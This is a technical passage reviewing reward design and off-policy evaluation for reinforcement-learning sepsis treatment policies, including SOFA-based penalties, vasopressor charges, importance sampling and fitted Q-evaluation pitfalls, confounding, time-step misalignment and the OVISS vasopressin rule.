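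Even the change in SOFA only partly meets the theorem's conditions, because nothing resets the potential to zero at the end. A survivor whose last score is 8 therefore receives 0.75 points less than one whose last score is 2, the same reduction as from a 2.5-percentage-point increase in mortality risk. Many doctors would accept a small preference for survivors with less organ failure, but it is a preference about outcomes and can change which policy is best. Wang, Zhao and colleagues' penalty on the current SOFA score violates the conditions more clearly, because a patient who stays at 10 loses a full point every two hours.

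Riachi and colleagues also conclude that the sepsis rewards of Raghu's team lack the required form. They repeat a criticism from Gottesman and colleagues that penalties for high SOFA scores may have added to the undertreatment of the sickest patients, since the patients who received the most treatment also had the highest scores. With the published weights, these penalties can explain only a little of the undertreatment. A patient whose score stays at 2 loses as much per step as one whose score stays at 20, and the total penalty over 72 hours is at most 0.45 points. The −15 for each of the many severely ill patients who died despite heavy treatment is far larger. The criticism applies better to the later formula, which subtracts about 18 points for a day at a score of 15.

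### A reward made from potentials alone

*medR* uses potentials for a different purpose. Its developers have a large language model choose the measurements that matter for a disease and write a reward function as computer code, while doctors check the choice of measurements. The reward has the form

$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)-\lambda\,C(a_t)$$

Here $\Phi$ is a health score. Each measurement adds to the score according to how close it is to normal, how recent it is and how much weight it has. The whole score shrinks over time, which is meant to discourage long stays. $C(a_t)$ is the intensity of the treatment, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the reward penalizes it.

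This reward has no term for survival. Under the theorem, adding potentials doesn't change the best policy for the underlying reward, which here is only the cost of treatment. If the health score were zero at the end, as the theorem requires, the potentials would cancel and the best policy would be to give no treatment. *medR* can favor treatment only if the patient's last health score stays in the total, in which case the program maximizes that score minus the cost of treatment. Its developers acknowledge that the guarantee assumes an underlying mortality reward, and say that they keep the form of potentials only to track changes in health.

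The researchers deliberately left death out of the reward because they consider it too noisy and too dependent on later events to teach the program which doses work. They use it to choose among the reward functions that the language model writes. One of the three tests checks how well a function's total reward matches a "ground truth" score for each patient. That score is the share of time that SOFA stayed close to its starting value, plus 1 if the patient survived. A patient who died but whose SOFA stayed close to its starting value throughout therefore scores the same as a survivor whose SOFA was never close to it. This means survival is traded off against organ failure in the selection of a reward function rather than in the reward itself.

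The developers compared *medR* with hand-made rewards on 7,501 sepsis patients. For patients who survived, its policy chose the same doses as doctors 27.7% of the time, compared with 27.5% for a reward based only on SOFA and 25.4% for one based only on survival. *medR* also had the highest estimated value, but its lead over the SOFA reward was within the margin of error. They calculated these values with rewards from another language model, so the values don't show how many patients would survive.

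### Rewards based on predicted death

An estimate of the patient's risk of death is an attractive potential because it converts directly into expected return. With terminal rewards of +15 and −15, a patient whose risk of death is $p$ has an expected return of $15-30p$, ignoring discounting. With this as the potential, a dose that lowers the risk from 40% to 30% earns 3 points immediately. The program gets feedback on each dose before the patient's outcome is known, and the designer doesn't have to decide how many SOFA points equal a death.

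*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) uses a similar reward. For each four-hour step that doesn't end in death or discharge, the reward is the decrease in a mortality index. If a patient's index falls from 40 to 30 in one step and rises to 35 in the next, the rewards are 10 and −5.

The main objection to these rewards is that a risk model learns from treated patients. It predicts how often patients in a given condition die with usual care, which can be very different from how often they would die untreated. Suppose that half of patients with very low blood pressure would die without a vasopressor, but doctors nearly always give one and only 15% die. The model will then estimate their risk at about 15%. If patients with normal pressure have a risk of 10%, restoring normal pressure appears to reduce risk by only 5 percentage points, much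 less than the drug's true benefit.

The error can also make treatment look harmful. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so a model that takes the dose as an input may predict a higher risk as soon as a doctor starts the drug. A reward based on that prediction would penalize the program for treating the patient.

The damage from a biased prediction depends on how the designer uses it. If the actual outcome remains the terminal reward and the prediction is added strictly as a potential, bias can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. If the designer drops the outcome or adds the prediction in some other form, the program can learn the bias as part of its goal. Riachi and colleagues found that a reward Peng and colleagues built on a mortality predictor in 2018 also did not use the prediction strictly as a potential.

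The policy in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* gave fluids in a pattern closer to giving none than to what doctors did. This may be because doctors give too much fluid, as some of the evidence behind the AI Clinician suggests. But it could also be because sicker patients in the records received more fluid, and comparing the policies can't distinguish between the two explanations.

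### Charging for vasopressors

Too much vasopressor can cut off blood flow to the gut, so some designers penalize the dose. Rewards that use SOFA already do this, even without a separate term, because the standard score rates circulation partly by how much vasopressor the patient receives. A high dose can account for up to 4 SOFA points. Under the formula of Raghu and colleagues, starting a high dose could lower the reward by as much as 0.5 points, the same penalty as a rise of 1.7 percentage points in mortality risk. Under the formula of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, it could lower the reward by 4 points, equivalent to a rise of 8 percentage points, with a further penalty for every step that the patient stays on the drug.

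Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, charge for the dose twice. MedGym is a set of simulated patients for testing treatment programs. Its developers fitted a separate model to the records of each of 770 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The reward at each moment is

$$b = -\text{SOFA} - \lambda_v \times \text{vasopressor dose}$$

and it accumulates over 96 hours. Their version of SOFA rates the circulation entirely by vasopressor dose, so the drug raises the SOFA term and then incurs a second penalty of its own. A dose above 0.25 µg per kg per minute adds about 4 points to SOFA, which means that a program should give it only if it improves the other organs by more than that. Since the reward has no term for death, nobody can work out how much added mortality risk would justify withholding the drug.

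The simulator also makes it hard for the drug to show a benefit. Blood pressure, the reason for giving a vasopressor, isn't among the six measurements that describe a patient. In the equations the developers wrote by hand, vasopressors raise lactate, reduce urine output and have no helpful effect. Any benefit has to come from a neural network that corrects these equations using the patient's record. On 70 test patients, policies tailored to the individual averaged a SOFA score of 6.4, compared with 8.0 for a single policy for everyone. But this score includes the dose, so a policy can improve it by giving less drug, whether or not the patient's organs recover.

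A second version of MedGym, for patients with dangerously low blood pressure, has a reward that a doctor could check more easily. Each moment with a mean arterial pressure between 65 and 80 mmHg earns 1 point, and the reward falls with the square of the distance outside that range. The reward also subtracts 0.8 times the square of the vasopressor dose, with the dose measured as a share of the maximum, because the developers assume that toxicity grows faster than the dose. Leaving lactate aside, a full dose that brings the pressure back into the range scores higher than no drug only if the untreated pressure would be below about 54 mmHg. For a half dose, the threshold is about 59 mmHg. Doctors usually aim for at least 65 mmHg, so they could judge from these thresholds whether the drug penalty is too large.

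Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing*, combined a drug charge with a reward for survival. Their program chooses doses of norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, and decides whether to add a second one, vasopressin. Survival earns +10 and death −10, and each step adds

$$-0.1\,(v + 2n - 1)$$

where $v$ is 1 if the patient receives vasopressin and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the norepinephrine dose in µg per kg per minute, up to 0.5. One step of vasopressin costs 0.1 points, the same as one step of norepinephrine at the maximum dose. Without discounting, 200 steps of vasopressin equal one death, so a single step is worth giving if it lowers mortality risk by more than half a percentage point. The discount factor of 0.95 makes the drug more expensive relative to later deaths. For a death 24 steps away, the risk would have to fall by 1.7 percentage points.

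The −1 inside the brackets gives the program 0.1 points for every step, whatever the treatment, so it slightly favors longer courses. Zou and colleagues say the formula is meant to keep doses within limits, but they don't explain the weights.

The penalty for using vasopressin did not keep its use low. Doctors in the records gave vasopressin 38.8% of the time, and most of the learned policies recommended it much more often. Other design choices seem to have affected the recommendations more than the penalty did. In one pair of models with the same reward, when the researchers doubled the maximum norepinephrine change per step from 0.1 to 0.2, vasopressin recommendations rose from 34.6% to 97.3% of the time. They report a "survival improvement probability" of up to 25.1%, but this compares the models' own estimates of future reward, including drug penalties, and is not an increase in the share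 of patients who survive.

These formulas apply the same penalty for a given dose to every patient. In contrast, a reward learned from clinical notes in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) penalized high doses in mild cases and favored moderate over minimal treatment in severe ones.

### Changing the reward and measuring the dose

The most direct way to test a reward weight is to change it, retrain the program on the same patients and compare the recommended doses. Festor and colleagues did nearly this when they added a 30-point penalty to the AI Clinician, and its dangerous recommendations fell by about 6%. Comparing separately published systems is much less informative. Raghu and colleagues' policy used vasopressors sparingly, as doctors did, while Wang, Zhao and colleagues' policy would have given them to 14.1% of patients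 in the first two hours, compared with the doctors' 10.7%. But the two teams used different patients, drugs and learning methods, so their rewards may not explain the difference.

*medR* trained policies with several rewards on the same patients and found that the hand-made rewards tended to produce higher doses than its own. This is expected, since only the *medR* reward penalizes treatment. But that reward also uses different measurements and gives survival no weight, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the dose reduction came from the penalty.

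For sepsis treatment, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, had two programs argue over which of two doses the patient's data better supported, and a model of a human judge picked the winner. They then mixed the verdict into the survival reward in systematically varied proportions. The judge strongly preferred the resulting policies, and their estimated performance hardly fell. This suggests that many doses are nearly tied on survival, so a second goal could guide the choice between them with little loss of survival. However, the main results don't report how much the doses changed.

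In the largest experiment with reward weights, which concerned ventilators, Roggeveen and colleagues studied 1,118 intensive care admissions of patients with COVID-19 in the Netherlands. Their program chose the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. Its intermediate rewards measured how well the lungs exchanged gases, and its terminal reward combined death, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge. The researchers tried six relative weights for the intermediate and terminal rewards, from 0.25 to 8, and trained 69,120 models.

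When scored with the weights they had been trained on, 17,182 policies did well. Only 56% of these still did well when scored with the other five sets of weights. A policy's apparent quality therefore often depends on weights that the designers could easily have set differently. The main results don't show how the ventilator settings changed from one weighting to the next.

Roggeveen and colleagues suggest that the policies that failed may have been overfitted, meaning that they had learned chance patterns in the data. Another possibility is that a policy trained to put lung function first did so, and then scored badly when survival counted for more. Rejecting all the failed policies favors treatments that look acceptable under all six weightings, which is cautious when nobody knows the right weights. But it can also discard the best policy for a patient with a clear view of what matters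 most.

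## Estimating a sepsis policy's value from past patients

Researchers estimate the scores of sepsis policies, such as the AI Clinician's 84.5 against 56.9 for doctors, from the records of patients whom the policies never treated. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline reinforcement learning. Three tested their policies in a prospective trial with people and two in a simulator, while the other 45 relied entirely on historical data.

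Off-policy evaluation requires that, for every kind of patient in those data, some doctors gave the treatment that the new policy would choose, a condition called *coverage*. The records must also include every *confounder*, meaning anything that affected both the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome. Researchers can check coverage by counting such cases. But as Gottesman and colleagues point out, no calculation can prove that the records include every confounder, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they do.

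### Reweighting patients whose doctors agreed with the policy

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have done. If doctors give the policy's dose to half of similar patients, each patient who received it counts double, to make up for those who received something else. For a whole course of treatment, the weights multiply. Patient $i$ has the weight

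$$w_i=\prod_{t=0}^{T_i-1}\frac{\pi_e(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation, $\pi_b$ is the doctors' behavior policy, and each term gives the probability of the dose $a$ that the patient received in state $s$. With $n$ patients and returns $G_i$, the ordinary and weighted estimates are

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_iG_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

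Suppose a course of treatment has ten steps, the policy picks a single dose at each step, and doctors choose that dose half the time. The chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy throughout is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. In a cohort of 10,000, about 10 patients match. Each has a weight of 1,024, and the other 9,990 or so have a weight of zero.

The survival estimate now depends entirely on those ten patients. If 20% of patients would die under the policy, the estimated mortality has a standard error of almost 13 percentage points, and there is about a one in nine chance that none of the ten died. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 1,600 matching patients, which would require a cohort of about 1.6 million.

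The number of matches also varies by chance, which can push the ordinary estimate outside the range of real returns. If there were 13 matches and all were survivors with a return of +100, the estimate would be 133, higher than any patient can score. The weighted form divides by the total weight, which keeps the estimate within the range but introduces some bias in small samples. Researchers used the weighted form, for example, to assess a learned rule for adding vasopressin in septic shock.

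The *effective sample size* measures how much information remains after weighting:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, this is $(10\times1{,}024)^2/(10\times1{,}024^2)=10$. The figure depends heavily on how often doctors already agree with the policy and on how long treatment lasts:

| Agreement at each step | Patients in 10,000 who match for 10 steps | Patients who match for 18 steps (72 hours) |
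|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | fewer than 1 |
| 70% | 282 | 16 |
| 80% | 1,074 | 180 |
| 90% | 3,487 | 1,501 |

Importance sampling therefore works best for policies that depart little from clinicians' decisions. Chance also matters more when researchers pick the best of many candidates. If 500 policies all had a true mortality of 20%, and each was estimated from a separate group of ten patients, about 54 would appear to have no deaths. The 500 candidate models for the AI Clinician were ranked by a lower confidence bound, which protects against lucky estimates only if the bound is reliable.

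One way to keep more patients is to evaluate a softened policy. Sun and Tang let the policy follow its own recommendation 90% of the time and draw from the doctors' usual choices otherwise. They also capped the weights, at $1.438^{H}$ for a course of $H$ steps. Applied to the example, the two changes have these effects:

| Estimate | Effective sample size | Share of total weight on patients who match throughout |
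|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 10 | 100% |
| Softened policy | 26 | 60% |
| Softened policy with capped weights | 164 | 8% |

In the last row, over 70% of the weight belongs to patients whose doctors departed from the recommendation exactly once. The estimate is steadier because it describes a policy closer to what doctors already do, which may be the more useful policy to evaluate. Gottesman and colleagues recommend allowing several doses in each state, partly because doctors would then choose among them anyway.

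Another variant, *per-decision* importance sampling, weights each reward only by the decisions before it. A patient's second-day lactate can then count even if treatment diverges from the policy on the third day. This doesn't help with an ordinary survival reward, because the only reward comes after the last decision. Frequent rewards for lactate or organ failure are much easier to evaluate, so researchers have a practical reason to use them as proxies for survival.

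### Predicting returns from single steps

*Fitted Q-evaluation* doesn't need whole courses that match. It trains a model $\hat q(s,a)$ to predict the return if a patient in state $s$ receives dose $a$ now and the policy chooses every later dose. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, describe it as a series of ordinary prediction problems. In round $k$, the model learns to predict the target

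$$y=r+\gamma\,\hat q_{k-1}\big(s',\pi_e(s')\big)$$

from the patient's state and dose, where $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\pi_e(s')$ is the dose the policy would choose there. The first round learns about immediate rewards only. Each further round carries information back by one step, until the prediction at admission reflects survival at the end. The policy's estimated value is the average of $\hat q(s_0,\pi_e(s_0))$ over patients' initial states.

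In the ten-step example, about 5,000 patients receive the policy's dose at any one step, and the model can learn from all of them, whatever happened to them later. The method joins pieces of different patients' courses into one that no patient followed. This is valid only if the recorded state contains everything that matters about the patient's past. If two patients have the same recorded state but one has been in shock for a day, the joined course may begin with the healthier patient and end with the sicker one.

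The prediction model also estimates values for combinations of state and dose that never occurred. These estimates are extrapolated from other patients, and later rounds of fitting use them as if they were data, so the final estimate can be stable but wrong. When few patients were treated as the policy recommends, importance sampling usually produces estimates that vary widely, which at least lets the researcher see that they are unreliable.

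*Doubly robust* estimates combine the two methods. They start from the model's prediction and correct it with what happened to the patient:

$$\hat V_t=\hat v(s_t)+\rho_t\left[r_t+\gamma \hat V_{t+1}-\hat q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\hat v(s_t)$ is the predicted return under the policy, $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the dose at step $t$, and the bracket is the model's error for this patient. The estimate is called doubly robust because it needs only the model or the weights to be right. If the model is right, its errors average zero, so bad weights don't bias the estimate, while correct weights let the correction remove any bias in the model. But if the policy allows only one dose at a step and the doctor gave a different one, $\rho_t$ is zero and the rest of the patient's record doesn't count toward the estimate. In the example, with a survival reward, recorded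 deaths still correct the prediction for only ten patients.

All these methods assume that the database records doses correctly. According to Zhao, a recorded dose may be an order that nobody carried out. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) also lists annotation errors and badly chosen dose categories as problems, and warns that ignoring them can produce misleading evaluations. If each recorded dose independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of ten-step courses contain at least one error, and a single error can change a course's weight from 1,024 to zero.

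### Different answers from the same sepsis records

Gottesman and colleagues tested several estimators on 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. They split the patients at random 50 times, learned a policy from 80% each time, and estimated its value on the other 20%. They discounted rewards by 0.95 per step over an average of 13 steps, so the 21% mortality under the doctors' care corresponds to a value of about 30, and zero mortality to about 50.

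The ordinary importance sampling estimates fell outside the possible range of −100 to 100 by many orders of magnitude. The most stable estimate, around 70, came from a model of how patients' states change, but it was also impossible because it would require zero mortality and stays about half as long.

The weighted estimates were more realistic, but they disagreed about which policy was best. The weighted doubly robust estimate was higher for the learned policy than for the doctors. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no model of patients, this advantage disappeared and never treating anyone had the highest estimate. Gottesman and colleagues suspect that some of the patient model's upward bias carried over into the doubly robust estimate. Both methods' estimates varied too widely for them to draw a firm conclusion.

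The weights explain much of this. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the learned policy's dose at every step. These 25 stayed for 3.7 steps on average, or about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for the whole group. The estimate was meant to describe two days of treatment for severe sepsis, but it came from a few patients who left or died within a day. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched 167 patients.

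The definition of a patient's state adds uncertainty that none of these figures include, since the comparison of estimators always used the same 750 states. As described earlier, a new random start for the grouping changed most recommendations. When the team used 200 states instead of 100, only 14% of recommendations matched the original ones. A new grouping also changes the evaluation, because it changes which patients count as similar when researchers estimate how often doctors gave a dose.

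That probability, $\pi_b$, is an estimate, because hospitals record the dose a doctor gave but not how likely the doctor was to choose it. Suppose doctors choose a dose half the time but a model estimates 40%. Over ten matching steps, the patient's weight is too large by a factor of $(0.5/0.4)^{10}$, or about nine. If the model makes this mistake for everyone, the weighted form cancels it. If it makes the mistake only for younger patients, they count nine times too much, and their better survival makes the policy look better than it is. Sun and Tang estimated $\pi_b$ from the most similar patients and left out results that used a neural network instead, because its effective sample sizes were too low.

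### Why withholding treatment can score well

Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients have mild sepsis and 5% of them die. The other 200 have severe sepsis, of whom 40% die with treatment and 80% without it. Doctors treat every severe case, so overall mortality is 12%. A new policy treats mild cases exactly as doctors do and leaves severe cases untreated. Its true mortality would be 20%.

No doctor left a severe case untreated, so those 200 patients all have a weight of zero. The weighted estimate comes from the mild cases alone and puts mortality at 5%. A policy that would cause 80 extra deaths appears to prevent 70, because treating the sickest patients as no doctor would removes them from the evaluation. With full coverage, the weights should average about 1, but here they average 0.8. The weighted estimate hides this shortfall because it divides by the total weight, so researchers need to check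 the weights separately.

Fitted Q-evaluation keeps the severe cases but has to estimate what their outcomes would have been without treatment. If it extrapolates from untreated mild cases, it can produce the same error, and the learning algorithm may already have chosen the policy based on a similar extrapolation.

Missing confounders can make inaction look better than it is, even when coverage is good. Doctors usually treat sicker patients, so if the records don't distinguish them from healthier ones, treatment seems to raise mortality. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), a method for having doctors examine individual patients' courses, warns that without enough information about severity and earlier illnesses, an evaluation could make never treating look like a good policy. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* also found that grouping dissimilar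 patients into the same state biased policies toward inaction. To address this, it grouped patients by the measurements most closely related to their treatment and outcome. This makes better use of recorded information but can't correct for confounders missing from the records.

Confounding can also make treatment look more effective than it is. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) found that their policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and much less in the last ten hours. Some families had decided with the doctor to stop life-prolonging treatment, but the data didn't include those decisions, so a program trained on it may wrongly attribute the deaths to stopping the drug.

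Cautious learning methods don't solve this. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* trained a steroid treatment policy with a method that lowers the estimated value of rarely used doses. The paper acknowledges that this method cannot remove the bias from how doctors selected patients for treatment, and it describes the policy as a source of hypotheses.

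### Plotting deaths against distance from the recommended dose

As simpler evidence, many studies also plot mortality against how far above or below the recommended dose each patient's actual dose was. The curve is often U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses agree. The AI Clinician study reported this pattern, which seems to show that following the policy saves lives.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both had the same U shape, and for vasopressors the plots for the learned, random and no-treatment policies were indistinguishable. For the no-treatment policy, the difference between the recommended and actual dose is the dose the patient received. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, even though following this policy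 would kill people.

The other curves look similar because of how the studies group doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so when researchers divide nonzero doses into quartiles, the typical dose in each of the lower three is tiny on the scale of the plot. Unless a policy recommends the top quartile, its recommended dose is close to zero and its curve nearly matches the no-treatment curve. Dose categories of equal width would avoid this, but would put almost all patients in the lowest few. Gottesman and colleagues advise against using such plots at all.

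Weighting patients to make the groups more alike improves this comparison but does not make it an experiment. A recent example is VentPilot, a program that recommends ventilator settings. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in a group of 283 and 3.1 more in a second group of 1,011. Nobody had assigned these patients to follow the program. Good progress may also lead to agreement between care and recommendations, since a patient who is recovering well may need only the ordinary settings that a program tends to recommend. Fitted Q-evaluation also favored VentPilot, but it relied on the same kind of recorded data.

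### Checking an estimate against known answers and clinical judgment

Researchers can run a policy in a simulator and measure the error in its estimated value. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues did this with simulated cancer patients and a policy of giving chemotherapy for 15 months, then none until month 30. With plenty of records, fitted Q-evaluation came within 1% of the true value. With fewer records, the error rose to 38% because no virtual patient had gone through some parts of the course. In a third dataset, a few patients with extreme responses caused an error of 23%.

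Hospitals have no true value to compare with, so the team looked for estimates that depended too much on single records. They defined the influence of a record $j$, meaning one step of one patient's treatment, as

$$\tilde I_j=\frac{|\hat v_{-j}-\hat v|}{|\hat v|}$$

where $\hat v$ is the estimated value and $\hat v_{-j}$ is the estimate without that record. Anything above 5% went to an expert for review. If an influential record led to a situation where no similar patient had received the policy's next dose, they rejected the evaluation without asking anyone.

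They then evaluated a policy for treating low blood pressure on 346 patients from MIMIC-III, with 6,863 recorded steps. Six steps exceeded the limit, and one of them alone changed the estimate by 29%. In that step, a patient's recorded blood pressure plunged while doctors did nothing, but the patient was alert and had normal urine output. An intensive care doctor concluded that the reading was probably an error or a harmless brief dip. In another case, a patient deteriorated suddenly and seemed to receive fluids one step late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. After the team corrected these two records, neither exceeded the limit.

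This uses a doctor's time efficiently and can find errors that a confidence interval would miss. It works best when most records have little influence. In the earlier ten-step example, if two of the ten matching patients died, removing any one patient would change the estimate by at least 7%, so a reviewer would have to question all ten records. The method is also poor at finding a mistake that affects thousands of patients in the same way, because removing one of them hardly changes the estimate.

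Comparing several estimators has a similar limit. Disagreement between them, as in the sepsis experiment, is a good reason to distrust a result, but agreement is weaker evidence because the estimators use the same records and can all be biased by the same missing confounder. Zhao recommends treating agreement only as a diagnostic.

### Time steps that mix up cause and effect

The late fluids were one patient's recording error, but cutting records into fixed time steps can create similar errors throughout a database. If a four-hour step combines all the measurements and doses from that period, the patient's state may include blood pressure readings taken after the drug was given. The program then learns to choose a dose partly from that dose's own effects, which it can't observe at the bedside before choosing. *Off by a beat* (2026), by Shengpu Tang of Emory University with Yao, Wiens and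 Parbhoo, examined how this kind of misalignment affects sepsis models.

The usual remedy, which Sun and Tang used in their own comparison of step lengths, is to pair each dose with measurements from the previous step. This prevents the program from using measurements taken after the dose, but Frost and colleagues found that it can reverse cause and effect in another way. They studied 12,238 intensive care patients who received continuous insulin. When doctors raised the dose after a high glucose reading, they typically did so within 14 minutes, so the reading and the dose increase usually fell into the same step. The program then treats the dose as a response to the previous step's glucose and the high reading as if it came after the insulin. This affected more than 70% of these pairs of readings and dose increases even with one-hour steps, and the share rose with longer steps.

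To find out whether this matters for patients, Frost and colleagues ran a trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A trained program acted as a competent but imperfect doctor, adjusting insulin at irregular intervals of ten minutes to two hours. They kept one copy of the resulting records unchanged and divided others into steps of ten minutes, two hours or four hours. They then trained three kinds of program on each copy and ran the learned policies in the simulator with the original irregular timing.

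All the policies trained on four-hour steps did worse than the program that had produced the records, and some scored up to 60% lower than policies trained on the original timing. On the two-hour and four-hour data, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved, but its predictions from the original records were fairly accurate. It probably overestimated the returns because the policies had learned to exploit patterns created by the time steps, and the evaluation used data with the same patterns.

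The effect may differ in size in sepsis. The simulated doctor acted at random times, while real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, and the program had only a few measurements. Still, 43 of the 50 studies in the team's review had converted their data to regular time steps, and four-hour steps are standard in sepsis research. Frost and colleagues recommend methods that use the actual time between decisions.

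Shorter steps partly solve this problem. Sun and Tang converted doses so that they could test each policy on data with other step lengths. One- and two-hour policies performed best overall when the learning method used a fixed model of doctors' choices, but the pattern changed when the model was learned alongside the policy. These results are also off-policy estimates. Shorter steps make importance sampling harder, because an 80-hour course has 80 decisions at one-hour steps instead of 20 at four-hour steps. Doctors often leave a dose unchanged from one hour to the next, so agreement at each step should be higher, but each weight is still a product of four times as many ratios.

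### Estimates in the units of the reward

These methods all estimate the average return, so the result is in the units the designer chose for the reward. Sun and Tang evaluated their policies with 100 points for survival, 0 for death and no discounting, so a value of 85 is an estimated survival rate of 85%. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) used ten-step records of 13,943 sepsis patients and rewarded each fall in the SOFA score. Without discounting, a value of 2 means that SOFA fell by an average of 2 points between the first step and the last. Even a perfect estimate of that fall would not measure how many patients died later. The study also kept only patients with at least ten recorded steps, which excluded anyone who died sooner.

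Better evaluation can't correct a bad reward. In the earlier example of two doses, the high dose scored 0.2 points higher on the survival reward despite much more kidney damage. More patients, complete records and a perfect estimator would only make researchers more certain of that lead. The high dose would also come out ahead in a randomized trial that used the same score.

Zhao's proposed "evidence ladder" keeps these questions apart. It has six rungs:

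1. whether the states, treatments and reward make clinical sense;
2. whether the records can support the comparison;
3. whether the policy improves the estimated outcome;
4. whether the result survives changes in patients, assumptions and reward weights;
5. whether using the policy helps in a prospective study;
6. whether the benefit lasts after hospitals adopt it.

Off-policy evaluation belongs to the third rung, where Zhao asks researchers to report several estimators, the effective sample size, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. The choice of reward belongs to the first rung, where designers should document who chose the objective and whose outcomes count. A good result on a higher rung doesn't replace that step. Zhao also wants researchers to test changes to the reward as a main analysis. If a small change in weights produces a very different policy, researchers have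 found a problem with the reward and don't yet know the best treatment.

Researchers could make the trade-off easier to see by estimating each outcome separately. Importance sampling weights depend on the doctors' policy and the one being evaluated, not on the reward, so the same weights can be used to estimate deaths, days on dialysis and hours of vasopressor treatment. Fitted Q-evaluation would need a separate model for each. The outcomes may move in different directions. In *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the paper on the MedGym simulators, effectiveness and safety did not always improve together. With separate estimates, a doctor could see, for example, that a policy is estimated to prevent one death per 100 patients but put three more on dialysis, and could disagree with the reward weights that ranked it first.

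## Vasopressin in septic shock: a learned rule and a randomized trial

Most learned sepsis policies are supported only by off-policy estimates. For the narrower decision of when to add the drug vasopressin in septic shock, a large randomized trial has also tested a closely related question. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used hospital records to learn a rule for this decision. The rule gave vasopressin to far more patients than doctors did, and started it when the dose of the first drug was lower. In October 2026, a trial with 3,959 patients found that a strategy of starting vasopressin early saved no more lives than waiting.

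### Why doctors disagree about the timing

High doses of norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, can disturb the heart's rhythm, damage heart muscle and weaken the immune response, as Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) explain in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*. Vasopressin is a natural hormone that narrows blood vessels through a different receptor, and patients in septic shock tend to have too little of it. Adding it early might spare them the highest norepinephrine doses.

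But vasopressin can reduce blood flow to the fingers or the gut, and some patients who get it early would have recovered without it. The evidence on its harms is limited. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) followed 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kg of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). Atrial fibrillation, an abnormal heart rhythm, developed in 9 of the 19 patients who got vasopressin sooner and in 5 of the 38 who passed the threshold without getting it. These groups are small, and doctors may have started vasopressin early in patients they were already worried about.

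The 2021 international guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when norepinephrine alone can't keep blood pressure up, but they set no firm norepinephrine dose at which to start it. The main earlier trial, VASST, tested whether to add vasopressin rather than when. *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* reports that 35.4% of patients on vasopressin and 39.3% of those on norepinephrine alone had died after 28 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports rates of 26.5% and 35.7% among patients with less severe shock. This subgroup result is a large part of the case for starting vasopressin early.

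Observational studies had similar findings. *The Eight Unanswered and Answered Questions about the Use of Vasopressors* describes one in which the odds of death rose by 20.7% for every additional 10 micrograms per minute of norepinephrine that patients were receiving when vasopressin began. But sicker patients need more norepinephrine, so the timing may not be the cause.

### What the OVISS reward contains

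Kalimouttou and colleagues trained their program on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then tested the rule it learned on another 628 patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other US hospitals. All had septic shock and were already receiving norepinephrine. The records ran in one-hour steps for up to 120 hours, and ended sooner if the patient left intensive care or had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours. The rule covered only whether to start vasopressin at each step, not the dose or when to stop.

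The reward combined death in hospital with four short-term measures. *OVISS*, a review on The Bottom Line, a website that appraises intensive care research, lists the points for each. The last column of the table shows these points divided by the 20 points for a death, without discounting.

| Event | Points | Equivalent change in the risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Death, applied to the last hour of the record | −20 | 100 percentage points |
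| Each hour survived | +1 | 5 points |
| Lower SOFA score within six hours | +3 | 15 points |
| Lower lactate within six hours | +1 | 5 points |
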